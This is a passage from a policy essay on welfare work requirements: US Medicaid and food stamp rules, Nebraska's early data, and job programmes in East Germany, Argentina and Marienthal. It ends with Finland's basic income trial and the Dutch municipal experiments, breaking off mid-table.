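Employment in the targeted age group fell from 42.4 to 38.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the change in comparison groups. The surveys were too small to rule out a modest gain. But Sommers and his co-authors found that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted were already meeting it or should have been exempt, so it could have moved few people into work. A third of those subject to the rule had heard nothing about it, and 44 percent were unsure whether it applied to them.

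A second round of surveys in late 2019 found that most of the lost coverage had come back after the court order and that employment had still not risen. Among people who had lost Medicaid during the previous year, half reported serious trouble paying medical debts and 64 percent put off taking medicines because of cost. Arkansas's unemployment rate was below 4 percent for most of this time, so a shortage of jobs cannot explain why employment did not rise.

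New Hampshire set a higher requirement of 100 hours a month in 2019. By the first reporting deadline, nearly 17,000 people, about 40 percent of those subject to the rule, had not shown that they met it. The state suspended the requirement in July before anyone lost coverage, and a court struck it down later that month.

Georgia's program, which opened in July 2023, instead offers Medicaid to poor adults who could not get it before, provided they document 80 hours a month. The state expected about 25,000 people in the first year and enrolled about 4,300. Nobody lost insurance through this rule, but it probably kept out many people who could not prove their hours. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that Georgia had spent about twice as much on administration as on medical care, though some of the administrative spending was the one-off cost of building computer systems.

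### The national rule

The July 2025 law that widened the food stamp time limit also created the first national work requirement in Medicaid. CMS calls it a "community engagement requirement" and summarizes its detailed regulations in *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). The requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in Medicaid's adult group, or in similar state experiments, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. It affects no one in states that never expanded Medicaid, such as Texas and Florida.

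An enrollee can meet the requirement with 80 hours a month of work, community service, an approved work program, or a mix of these. Studying at least half-time also counts, as does a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone earning $20 an hour reaches that income in 29 hours. As with food stamps, looking for work does not count.

The exemptions include people who are pregnant or recently gave birth, parents and caretakers of a child under 14 or a disabled person, medically frail people, Native Americans, veterans with a total disability rating, former foster youth and people in treatment for addiction. Members of a household on food stamps are also exempt if the food stamp work rules already apply to them.

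The national rule is gentler than Arkansas's in some respects and reaches further in others.

| | Arkansas, 2018–19 | National rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ages covered | 30 to 49 at first | 19 to 64 |
| Parents exempt if a child at home is | under 18 | under 14 |
| When enrollees must show compliance | Every month | At application and at each renewal, normally every six months |
| Months they must comply | All but two in a calendar year | At least one between renewals, or more if the state chooses |
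| After losing coverage | Locked out until January | Free to reapply at any time |

The number of months of compliance a state requires can greatly affect how long a low-wage worker keeps coverage after losing a job. Suppose a warehouse worker renews in January and loses the job at the end of February. If the state requires one month of compliance, the February wages are enough for the July renewal, and the worker has until the next January to find another job. If the state requires several months or checks every quarter, coverage could end much sooner. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported that Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana and New Hampshire planned to look back over longer periods than the law requires, and that Indiana and New Hampshire would also check quarterly.

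The income test might protect some laid-off workers for longer. The regulations define monthly income as the household income used to determine Medicaid eligibility, which generally includes unemployment insurance. On a plain reading, a person receiving at least $580 a month in unemployment benefits would satisfy the requirement until those benefits ran out.

If a state cannot verify that someone meets the requirement, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply before it refuses or ends coverage. People who lose Medicaid this way cannot get the usual subsidy for private insurance, so for most of them the alternative is to go without insurance.

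### The exception for high unemployment

States may excuse people for a month because of a short-term hardship, such as living in a county with high unemployment. A county qualifies if its rate is at least 8 percent or at least one and a half times the national rate. The second threshold is lower unless the national rate is above about 5.3 percent.

This trigger is more generous than the one Congress left in the food stamp program, where most states need unemployment above 10 percent. With national unemployment at about 4 percent, a state could keep an unemployed adult in a county at 7 percent on Medicaid while the same person lost food stamps. But the exception is optional, and a state that wants it must adopt the whole list of hardships, which also covers hospital stays, long trips for medical care and federally declared disasters. CMS assumes that three-quarters of states will do so. It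 has also ruled out approving experiments that waive the requirement, so states have no other way to suspend it where jobs are scarce. Like the food stamp threshold, both Medicaid measures would miss people who lose work to AI and stop looking.

### How many people the government expects to lose coverage

CMS estimated that the work requirement, apart from the 2025 law's other changes, would leave about 15 percent of the adult group without Medicaid coverage. Of every 100 people in the group, it removed about 26 for exemptions and hardship. It expects 12 percent of the other 74, or about nine people, not to meet the requirement. Of the 91 who comply or qualify for an exception, it expects 7 percent, or about six people, to lose coverage or be refused it for administrative reasons.

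The government estimates that roughly two in five people who lose coverage will have met the requirement or had a valid reason not to. The estimate is based on recent ordinary Medicaid renewals, in which about 12 percent of people lose coverage for procedural reasons. CMS assumed that about half of those people still qualified. It projected 2.3 million fewer enrollees in fiscal 2027, 3.1 to 3.3 million fewer in later years, and $350.3 billion less federal spending over ten years. It made the 2027 projection before it gave states the option of a delay.

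Outside forecasts are mostly higher. The Urban Institute expects enrollment to fall by 3 to 7 million in 2028, ABC17 News reported. Manatt Health's *CMS’ Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* projects average losses of 8.2 million a year between 2027 and 2034 and attributes 1.8 million of them to the way CMS wrote the regulations. It assumes that 40 percent of people subject to the requirement lose coverage, a rate taken largely from New Hampshire. That may be too pessimistic, because New Hampshire required 100 hours every month, and the 17,000 people behind the rate had missed the first deadline in a new system, with no chance to correct the problem. CMS's figure may be too optimistic, because it is based on renewals in which enrollees had to prove their income but not their hours.

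### The case for the requirement

The administration mainly argues that work improves people's lives as well as their finances. CMS cites research linking stable employment to better physical and mental health, and loneliness to a higher risk of death. It accepts that healthier people are also more likely to work. Most of this research can't show whether requiring a person to work would make them healthier.

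Supporters also think that free insurance gives people less reason to take a job, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in its Medicaid program, and researchers led by Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that coverage had no significant effect on employment. But Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo found a large rise in employment, mostly in jobs of at least 20 hours a week, after Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its program in 2005. The people in Tennessee generally had higher incomes than ordinary Medicaid enrollees, and they could not have kept their coverage by working, so their response is weak evidence of how people would react to a work requirement.

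Defenders of the work requirements care about cost and fairness as much as employment. Tradeoffs' *Meet the man launching Trump's Medicaid work requirements months early* (2026) reports that they expect the policy to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. CMS says that Medicaid for able-bodied adults should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout", and that the money should go first to older people, children and people with disabilities. It also points out that food stamps and cash welfare already have work requirements. The argument that people should work in return for benefits does not depend on the requirements raising employment, but it is harder to make when the person who loses coverage was working all along.

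Defenders of Arkansas's work requirement argue that many of the people who lost coverage had found jobs. In March 2019 Alex Azar, then the federal health secretary, told senators that only about 1,500 of the 18,000 had reapplied when they could, and took this as a sign that the rest were working. The state also checked its list against a register of new hires and counted several thousand people who had started work. Neither figure has a comparison group, and low-wage workers often change jobs even without a work requirement. The share of people without insurance also rose, so it is unlikely that most of those who lost coverage had found insurance through an employer.

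A better argument is that Arkansas is a poor guide to the national rule because it ran its own rule badly and briefly. Under the national rule, people can reapply at once and must provide proof less often, and states must search their own records first. CMS similarly left data from the earlier state programs out of its forecast because those programs had reinstated people or enrolled only volunteers. It did conclude from them that awareness, clear rules and easy reporting affect how many people comply.

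The agency's claim about employment is less well supported. It values the extra work at a net $52 billion a year. It reasons that at least half of able-bodied adults on Medicaid did not work, so for 80 percent to comply, at least 30 percent must start work or another approved activity. It estimates that between 1.0 and 4.4 million people would do so, depending on how strictly states check. It values each new hour at $24.84 of output and subtracts $12.92 for what the person gives up.

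But CMS took its compliance rates from survey data on what enrollees already do. In its enrollment forecast, it assumed that people out of work for reasons other than illness, disability or caregiving would not comply, and it left out any rise in employment because it could not quantify one with the available data. The $52 billion is therefore the value of a change in behavior that CMS assumed. Arkansas is the only state where researchers have looked for such a change after the rule took effect, and they did not find one.

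### Nebraska

Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months before it had to. New applicants must show that they met the requirement in the month before they applied. Existing members are checked when their coverage comes up for renewal, beginning with those whose eligibility ended on 31 July and continuing through June 2027, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. They must have met the requirement for one month since their last renewal. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, asked, "Why wait?" and argued that the rule would help members towards economic stability.

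Nebraska had good reason to think it was ready. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that, among people who kept their coverage before the rule, the state had renewed 88 percent using only data it already held (an "ex parte" renewal). About 70,000 enrollees would have to meet the new requirement, and the state expected that 72 percent of them would not need to do anything, a spokesperson told KFF Health News for *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*.

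If a cashier earns $700 a month at a supermarket, the state can use the employer's payroll data to confirm that the earnings exceed the required $580 and renew coverage automatically. Someone who earns $700 a month in cash by cleaning four houses a week also meets the requirement, but no database shows it. The state sends a letter, and the cleaner has 30 days to produce notes or receipts from the four households. If the letter goes to an old address, or the cleaner does not understand it, coverage ends in a procedural denial. A volunteer at a food bank would have the same problem, and so would someone whose illness has not yet appeared in medical claims.

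Nebraska released the first figures in September. Joan Alker, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families and opposes the requirement, analyzed them in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it under the new rule. Information the state asked for was missing for 92 percent of those who lost coverage at renewal and 84 percent of applicants refused because of the requirement. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enroll for "any other reason", and it is not clear how many of them had trouble with the new paperwork.

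Of the people who kept their coverage, 61 percent were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. The state renewed coverage for 2,449 people because they met the requirement, 97 percent of them by meeting the $580 income threshold.

These numbers show that Nebraska's requirement works mainly as a test of records. Hardly anyone who passed did so by documenting volunteer hours or classes, and few of those who lost coverage had told the state they were not working. The numbers don't show how many of the 92 percent were working or exempt. Some people ignore a renewal letter because they have moved, found insurance through a job or know they no longer qualify. If CMS's assumption about ordinary renewals held here, about half of the 92 percent would still have been eligible. Matching their names to wage records and medical claims would show how many were.

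The 97 percent figure covers only people who passed, and a payroll record is the easiest proof for the state to find, so we can learn little from it about the people who failed. It also doesn't quite measure work, because the regulations use household income and a partner's wages could put someone over the $580 threshold.

Other states may do worse than Nebraska. Georgetown CCF's *The new Medicaid work reporting requirements are here* (2026) notes that Nebraska began by accepting people's own statements that they met the requirement or were exempt. In a survey by KFF and the Georgetown center, 29 of the 43 states planned to do the same. The federal regulations let them do so only during 2027. From 2028, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS’ Medicaid work rules*, a state can accept a person's word only once during their enrollment, and only about medical frailty or special medical needs.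 People who work for cash will then have to find written evidence. Some states also run their programs on decades-old computer systems.

Automatic checks work best when most people have an employer who reports their wages. They do not help someone who has just lost such a job and has no exemption, because there are no longer wage reports to renew their coverage. Some states may use AI to read payslips and match records, but this would not help people who have not worked enough hours.

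### The ruling on medical frailty

Illness is one of the most common grounds for exemption, so the definition of "medically frail" affects many people. The June regulations required people with a qualifying condition to also show that it significantly impaired their ability to meet the work requirement. On 29 June, 25 states and the District of Columbia sued CMS, arguing that it had gone further than the law allowed. According to 80 Million's newsletter article *26 States vs. CMS*, the plaintiffs offered to hold back their request for an emergency order if the agency delayed the January start by six months. The agency did not agree, and the judge refused to block the regulations before they took effect on 31 July.

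On 29 October a federal judge in Boston struck down the extra condition but left the work requirement itself in place. Under the June rule, a woman with a serious heart condition would have needed evidence of both the diagnosis and what it stopped her doing. Now the diagnosis can be enough, according to *HR 1 Implementation* (2026), a timeline kept by LeadingAge, an association of services for older people. Medicaid's claims records contain diagnoses but rarely show whether a patient could manage 80 hours of work, so the ruling should let states exempt more people without writing to them.

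### The delay

Two weeks later, on 13 November, CMS gave states the six months they had asked for, so any state may wait until 1 July 2027 to remove or refuse people who do not show that they meet the requirement. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that these states must still check everyone from January but can suspend the penalty. They will therefore learn how many people their systems would have cut off before anyone loses coverage, as New Hampshire did in 2019. If states publish those counts, researchers will have a much better measure of procedural denials than Nebraska's early figures.

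States had until 11 December to decide whether to use the delay. By 20 November, four states, including Connecticut and California, planned to use it (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026). By 24 November, about a dozen had said they would (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026). Iowa refused the delay and kept its own start date of 1 December. On 8 December, Minnesota chose to wait until July, which affects about 243,000 people (MPR News, *Minnesota delays Medicaid work requirements by 6 months*, 2026).

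States that wait are also hoping that Congress will reverse the changes. Democrats, who want to do so, take control in January, although President Trump could veto a repeal. The experience with food stamps gives states another reason for caution. In Arizona, the number of recipients has fallen by about half since June 2025, and state officials blame their own difficulty in carrying out the new requirements.

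## Work supplied by the state: East Germany, Argentina and Marienthal

American states do not have to offer a place in a work or training program to everyone the food stamp time limit covers, but a government can supply the work itself. Germany did this in the former East after 1990, when whole industries collapsed, and Argentina did it during the financial crisis of 2002. From 2020, an Austrian town guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year.

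### East Germany after 1990

East German firms lost most of their markets soon after the currency union of July 1990. They had to pay wages in West German marks, customers at home switched to western goods, and buyers in the Soviet bloc could no longer afford their products. Employment fell from about 9.7 million in 1989 to about 6.2 million in 1993, and manufacturing lost more than two-thirds of its jobs.

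The government responded with several measures at once. In the spring of 1991 about two million East Germans were on short-time work, many with no working hours, and hundreds of thousands took early retirement or joined training courses. Employment offices also paid for temporary jobs under an existing West German job-creation program known as ABM. Enrollment in the program in the east peaked at close to 400,000 in 1992, when about 1.2 million people were registered as unemployed. Without these jobs, registered unemployment might have been a third higher.

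A town, charity or specially founded company ran each project and employed the participants, usually for a year, while the employment office paid most or all of their wages. The jobs had to be "additional in nature and of value for society" (Thomsen 2007, *Evaluating the Employment Effects of Job Creation Schemes in Germany*). Crews dismantled disused factories, cleared polluted land and staffed youth clubs. Limiting projects to additional work protected ordinary firms, though building and landscaping companies still complained that subsidized crews were taking their contracts.

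Officially, the schemes existed to get hard-to-place people back into ordinary jobs, and they did this badly. *The employment effects of job-creation schemes in Germany* (Caliendo, Hujer and Thomsen, 2008) compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined, and followed both for nearly three years. For most groups, taking part either reduced the chance of having an unsubsidized job or made no measurable difference. The long-term unemployed were an exception, because towards the end of the period participants were doing better than the people they were matched with. Caliendo and colleagues therefore advised the government to aim the schemes at the long-term unemployed.

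The data came from official records of more than 11,000 people who entered the schemes in 2000, a decade after the collapse, according to a companion paper, *Sectoral Heterogeneity in the Employment Effects of Job Creation Schemes in Germany* (2005). Florian Kraus, Patrick Puhani and Viktor Steiner had similarly found that in the early 1990s participants were less likely to get a stable ordinary job than comparable unemployed people. Both studies could make the schemes look worse than they were if caseworkers chose people with problems that the records do not show.

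Part of the damage probably came from lock-in. Participants worked full time, earned close to an ordinary wage and had a contract for a year, so looking for another job was harder and less urgent. Suppose that 3 percent of the unemployed people in a district find an ordinary job each month. After a year, about 31 of every 100 people outside the scheme have found one, while participants are only starting to look. Participants would catch up only if the scheme had made them far more attractive to employers. If only 1 percent find a job each month, the gap after a year is about 11 in every 100, so lock-in does less harm where jobs are scarcer.

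The benefit rules gave participants another reason not to leave. Until the end of 2003, a year in a scheme renewed a person's right to unemployment insurance, so some people alternated between schemes and benefits for years.

Later employment is a narrow measure of what the schemes achieved in 1992, when there were far fewer than 400,000 vacancies for their participants. Studies of later employment don't count the wages the schemes paid, the pension contributions they kept up or the land they cleaned up. Ivanov, Pfeiffer and Pohlan (2020) found that a more recent German job-creation program improved participants' wellbeing and social integration.

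Short follow-up periods can also miss gains that take decades to appear. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) cites research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation projects during the Great Depression. The research found that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lifetimes, but it found no short-run improvement in their employment or wages. Because participants were young, they had much more time to benefit than a 50-year-old steelworker would.

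### Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas

At the end of 2001 Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt and then gave up the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar. By May 2002 unemployment had reached 21.5 percent. The share of people living in poverty rose from 37 to 58 percent in a year.

In January 2002 Argentina's government introduced Plan Jefes y Jefas (the plan for male and female heads of household). It paid 150 pesos a month, about half the average income per person, to unemployed household heads with a child under 18 or a disabled dependent. By late 2002 it covered about two million households. *Social Protection in a Crisis*, the main evaluation, is by Galasso and Ravallion, two economists at the World Bank, which helped to finance the program.

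The government first advertised the benefit as open to everyone eligible, with no work condition. But officials could check only whether an applicant held a registered job, and more than half of Argentine workers had informal ones. After stories spread of local civil servants signing up their wives, the government added a work condition, hoping that only people in need would accept it, as in Besley and Coate's model. Participants had to spend 20 hours a week on community work, training or school, or take a job with a private firm, which received a wage subsidy for six months. The World Bank wanted 90 percent of participants to meet the condition.

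Local governments and charities had to organize the work within months, and many could not supervise it. In a national household survey in October 2002, about 80 percent of participants said they did something in return for the money, but only 64 percent reported the full 20 hours. Of those who met the requirement, 78 percent reported exactly 20 hours. Local governments may have offered everyone the minimum, or participants may have reported the required hours regardless of how many they worked.

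Most participants were not the unemployed heads of household the government had in mind. Women made up 69 percent of participants, and 57 percent were not heads of household. A year earlier, 43 percent had been working, 38 percent had been neither working nor looking for work, and only 19 percent had been unemployed. About a third failed even the looser test that Galasso and Ravallion used, which required a dependent child or disabled relative and no registered job. About four in five of the economically active adults who passed that test were not receiving the benefit.

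Most of the money still went to poor people. About half of the participants came from the poorest fifth of families, and nine in ten were below the official poverty line. Trabajar, the smaller program that Jefes replaced, strictly enforced 30 to 40 hours of work a week and drew 80 percent of its workers from the poorest fifth. This supports the idea that a demanding work test screens people better than a weak one. But Trabajar also chose its projects to benefit poor communities, so the required hours may not fully explain the difference.

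Galasso and Ravallion compared participants with similar people who had applied but were not yet receiving the money. They estimated that, of every 100 participants, 26 would otherwise have been unemployed, 23 would have been outside the labor force, and most of the rest would have been working. By their estimate, the program lowered the unemployment rate by about 2.5 percentage points, to 17.8 percent. The national statistics office had calculated a drop of 5.8 points by assuming that every participant would otherwise have been unemployed. Even the smaller drop came mostly from counting the program's own work as employment.

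In Argentina, participants lost about 50 pesos a month in other earnings, or about a third of the benefit. People who had been out of work before the program lost no earnings, while those who had been working lost earnings equal to most of the benefit. Some participants reportedly paid local political brokers about 50 pesos a month for their place in the program, but only about one in ten had registered through a broker, so these payments cannot account for most of the loss.

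The program hardly changed the poverty rate, because 150 pesos was rarely enough to lift a family above the poverty line. It had a larger effect on the share of people who could not afford enough food, which was 27.5 percent, compared with an estimated 29.6 percent without the program. Among participants, an extra one in ten would have been unable to afford enough food. A program for the unemployed could offset only part of the fall in household incomes, because about three-quarters of it came from lower real wages among people who had kept their jobs.

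Jefes had no time limit. Ana Iturriza, Arjun Bedi and Robert Sparrow later found that participants moved into employment more slowly than similar people outside the program, and that the difference was greater for women. The economy still recovered, and unemployment was below 10 percent by 2008, according to the World Bank (2017). From the mid-2000s the government moved many mothers to a family benefit that depended on their children's schooling and health checks rather than on work.

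### Marienthal in 1931 and in 2020

Marienthal, a settlement near Vienna, depended on a single textile factory. When the factory closed during the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the settlement in the winter of 1931–32, using surveys, official records and observation. They published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933.

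The researchers in Marienthal found that people did less once they had unlimited free time. Borrowing from the library fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for loans. They sorted households by attitude into unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic, and found far more resignation than revolt. Benefit rules made idleness worse, because claimants who did casual work could lose their whole benefit. One man lost his for helping to fell trees in return for firewood.

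Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others, a shared purpose, a recognized position and a reason to be active. The 1933 study could not test this because it had no comparison group, and poverty and idleness had begun at the same time.

From October 2020 to March 2024, the employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every Gramatneusiedl resident who had been unemployed for at least a year, or nine months for those who joined at the start. Participants first took about eight weeks of training. Some then found work with ordinary employers, and the service paid their full wage costs for three months and two-thirds for another nine. Most of the others joined a new social enterprise, where they did work such as carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. Full-time pay was the minimum in the collective agreement, about €1,500 a month,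 while the average wage in the municipality was €3,308.

The service adapted jobs to participants, giving lighter tasks to those with health problems and letting those with caring duties work part time. One 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, took a job documenting the town's industrial history at the local museum. The average participant had been unemployed for five of the previous ten years, and about half of participants had only compulsory schooling.

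Kasy and Lehner helped to design the program and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, schooling, health and work history, and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, they surveyed both groups.

The early group had been employed for 53 percent of the days since the program began and the later group for 6 percent. Monthly income averaged €1,280 in the early group and €888 in the later group. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, the early group scored 0.73 and the later group 0.58. The early group also did better on a questionnaire based on Jahoda's list, mainly because they felt more recognized and had less financial strain. Anxiety, depression and physical health did not change measurably.

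The improvement in how people structured their time, the most famous theme of the 1933 study, was small enough to be due to chance. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment also cannot separate the benefits of the job from those of the extra money. Kasy and Lehner argue that an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain gains of this size, but they had no group that received the same sum without a job.

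To follow people for longer, the researchers compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Most of the gains in income and wellbeing remained in February 2022. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 days in the other towns. Subsidized jobs accounted for 518 of the 555 extra days. Unsubsidized employment rose by 29 days, or 17 percent, from 169 days to 198.

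Kasy and Lehner compared the local labor market with a weighted average of other towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. Long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any comparison town. Total unemployment was about one point lower than expected, but that gap could easily have arisen by chance. Short-term unemployment did not rise systematically, as it would have if program workers had taken other people's jobs. If every program job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen by half, and the method would probably have detected it. If only one in five had done so, the method could have missed it.

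People unemployed for less than nine months found work faster in Gramatneusiedl than in the comparison towns, so the prospect of a guaranteed job does not seem to have tempted them to stop searching and wait for it. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the numbers are small.

The program tested how work affects people who have been without it for a long time, but not in a town without jobs, as Marienthal was in 1931. About 5 percent of working-age residents would have been unemployed in 2021 without the program, and the social enterprise could find customers in an otherwise functioning economy.

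### Cost, supervision and useful work

| | East German schemes | Plan Jefes y Jefas | Marienthal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Close to an ordinary wage | 150 pesos a month, well below the minimum wage | The agreed minimum, about €1,500 a month |
| Yearly cost per place | Roughly a year's wage | About 1,800 pesos (around $500), plus materials | Planned at just under €30,000 |
| Typical work | Clearing sites, demolition, social services | Basic community work, training or school | Carpentry, tailoring, gardening, renovation |
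| Compulsion | Offices could suspend the benefit of people who refused a place | 20 hours a week for the benefit, loosely enforced | Training compulsory, job voluntary |
| Move into ordinary jobs | No better or worse than similar unemployed people, except the long-term unemployed | Slower than similar people outside the program | 29 more days over three and a half years |

Argentina could create two million places in a year because each one cost little. The case study *Argentina*, from the Levy Economics Institute, which favors job guarantees, reports that the plan initially cost less than 1 percent of national output. At that cost, participants received a small payment and little supervision. Marienthal's 45 or so social enterprise workers, by contrast, had instructors, social workers and access to occupational physicians.

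The state would have spent much of the planned cost of the Marienthal job guarantee anyway. A 2023 presentation on the project, *Modellprojekt Arbeitsplatzgarantie Marienthal*, compares the planned cost of just under €30,000 with an estimated fiscal cost of €31,474 without the guarantee, including lost taxes and social insurance contributions. These figures suggest that the guarantee would cost nothing extra, but spending records show that it cost somewhat more. Counting benefits and program costs, Kasy and Lehner found that the authorities spent €1,092 a month on each eligible person, against €850 in the comparison towns. The employment service's own report, AMS Niederösterreich (2026), puts the net cost at €102 per person a month.

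These figures are averages over everyone eligible, including months when they were not in a program job, after deducting what the enterprise earned. A much larger program would probably save less per place, because it would also attract people who would soon have found work on their own. At €30,000 a place, the 400,000 places that East Germany had in 1992 would cost €12 billion a year before any savings. Opponents of a national guarantee in Austria regularly cite its cost, according to Lehner (2025). The pilot was not extended. Kontrast, a news site linked to the Social Democrats, reported that an ordinary employment program without a guarantee replaced it in April 2024.

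A work program may run out of useful tasks before it runs out of money. Public work that nobody else would do avoids displacing ordinary workers, but it may teach participants little that an employer would pay for. Work that customers want is better preparation for a job, but it competes with existing firms. Gramatneusiedl could find work for 13 carpenters and seven tailors, but a region that had lost a third of its jobs would need thousands of such posts when local customers had less to spend. Services such as care for older people could absorb more workers, though not everyone who loses a factory or office job can do them well.

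In *Marienthal.reversed*, Quinz and Flecker interviewed participants and concluded that the benefits also depended on whether the work was purposeful and suited each person's health and circumstances. They found three kinds of participant. Some had health problems or broken careers and were grateful for any stable job. Others used the program to prepare for ordinary employment. A third group had given up on employers and wanted something fulfilling to do until retirement. If the program is judged only by whether participants later get ordinary jobs, it can succeed only with the second group.

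Compulsion seems to have mattered little in Marienthal. Everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it, although refusing carried no penalty. But the training was compulsory and the jobs paid clearly more than unemployment benefit, so fewer people might have accepted a worse offer. Still, a real job offer makes it much easier to judge whether someone is willing to work, which British officials in the 1920s tried to determine by interview.

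If the state offers better jobs, people may prefer them to ordinary ones. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* describes how young citizens of the Gulf states often chose to stay unemployed and wait for secure, well-paid government posts rather than take private jobs. The American subsidized jobs programs of 2009 limited this risk by placing many people directly with private firms and ending the subsidy after a set period. The Marienthal program limited it by paying only the minimum for each occupation. Where private employers are not hiring, people have fewer ordinary jobs to turn down, but a government that pays well would have to be ready to lower its offer or restrict entry when hiring resumes.

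## Benefits with fewer conditions: Finland, the Netherlands and Germany

Residents of Marienthal could refuse a job without penalty, but they still had to attend the training. Finland and the Netherlands ran experiments in which some unemployed people kept their benefit whether or not they looked for work. Germany eased its conditions for millions of people, partly because its highest court objected to the harshest sanctions. It returned to stricter rules in July 2026.

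### Finland's basic income

In December 2016 Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, drew 2,000 names at random from about 175,000 people aged 25 to 58 on the minimum unemployment benefit. For the next two years it paid each of them a tax-free basic income of €560 a month, with no duty to look for work. The amount was about the same as their previous benefit after tax, and they kept all of it if they found a job. Parliament had made participation compulsory by law, so the results do not depend on who volunteered.

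The basic income lifted the job-search requirement and also let recipients keep more of what they earned. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) estimates that, after taxes and lost benefits, a job at €2,000 a month, a typical wage for a full-time cleaner, would have left someone on the ordinary benefit about €690 a month better off than not working, and a basic income recipient about €1,150 better off.

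In the first year, recipients worked an average of 1.5 days more than the control group, which worked 49 days. The margin of error runs from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. In a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, welfare recipients responded strongly to a wage top-up for full-time work. If the Finns had responded similarly, their employment would have risen by about 25 percent, but the results rule out a rise of more than 11 percent.

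The better reward for work and the lack of obligations may have canceled each other out. Verho and colleagues think this unlikely, because recipients made little use of their freedom. In 2017 they spent about 97 days in training and other programs, only 11 percent fewer than the control group, and about two-thirds of them still agreed on an employment plan with a caseworker. The programs paid supplements that raised a typical participant's benefit by about 14 percent, so many people had a financial reason to keep attending.

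Many recipients were also less free of conditions than the design suggests. For 42 percent of them, the old benefit had been worth more than €560 because it included a supplement for children. They could claim the difference only by registering as jobseekers and following the ordinary rules. The Nomad Today reported that employment improved in both years among recipients with children, who were the most likely to have kept their old duties. That might mean the duties helped, but the groups were small and the researchers made many such comparisons.

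Lifting the job-search rule also seems to have kept some people off sickness benefits. Petrongolo found the opposite effect when Britain tightened its rule. Recipients drew about €116 each in sickness benefits in the first year, compared with €216 in the control group. Sickness benefits paid about the same as unemployment benefits but did not require people to look for work. Verho and colleagues suggest that some recipients put off applying for sickness benefits during the experiment.

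### The second year

In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group, which worked 77, a statistically significant difference. But on 1 January 2018 the government had introduced an "activation model" for unemployed people. It cut their benefits by 4.65 percent for three months if, in the previous three months, they had neither worked for 18 hours nor spent five days in a program. The control group faced the full cut, while basic income recipients faced it only on any unemployment benefit they drew on top of the €560.

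The lottery still shows that recipients worked more than the control group in 2018, but not whether the basic income or the new rule caused the difference. The basic income's effect was larger than 6.6 days if the new rule increased the control group's work, and smaller if the rule reduced it.

Hämäläinen and Verho (2020), in *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, thought the second possibility more likely. The control group spent more time in programs, which may have had a lock-in effect. Its members also took more odd jobs that paid too little to count in the employment measure, perhaps because 18 hours of work was enough to avoid the cut. Hämäläinen and Verho estimated the effect of the basic income at 1.5 to 6 days of employment a year. On their reading, part of the recipients' lead in 2018 is evidence against the activation model.

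The effects on wellbeing look larger but rest on weaker evidence. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), recipients felt less mental strain than the control group and had a more positive view of their finances. They also rated their satisfaction with life higher, at 7.3 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8. These figures come from a telephone survey that Kela commissioned near the end of the experiment. Only about 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered, and recipients who were pleased with the payment may have been more likely to respond. Recipients who worked also had more money, so the survey cannot show how much of the gain came from removing the conditions.

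### The Dutch municipal experiments

In the Netherlands, municipalities run social assistance, the means-tested benefit of last resort. Between 2017 and 2019, Deventer, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg, Utrecht and Wageningen tested three changes. They released some claimants from the duty to look for work and take part in programs. They gave others more intensive help, which in Deventer meant meeting a caseworker every two weeks. A third group could keep more of their wages for the whole experiment, in most cities half, up to about €200 a month. The ordinary rules let claimants keep a quarter for six months. Some cities combined the changes, and every city assigned claimants to the groups at random.

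The CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, evaluated the effects on employment and concluded that only three cities gave usable results (de Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluatie experimenten Participatiewet*). The results from Nijmegen and Tilburg were not usable because the control group had been doing better than the other groups before the experiment began. In Groningen, the problem was that the invitation letter told people which group they were in. The control group then did better than a random group that had never heard of the experiment, possibly because its members took their assignment as a challenge.

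In Deventer, where both exempted groups could also keep more of their earnings, no change had a measurable effect. Utrecht and Wageningen tested the three changes separately. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points, after 16 months in Utrecht and 24 months in Wageningen. Asterisks mark the only two statistically significant results.

| | Utrecht: over 12 hours a week | Utrecht: over 27 hours | Wageningen: over 12 hours | Wageningen: over 27 hours |
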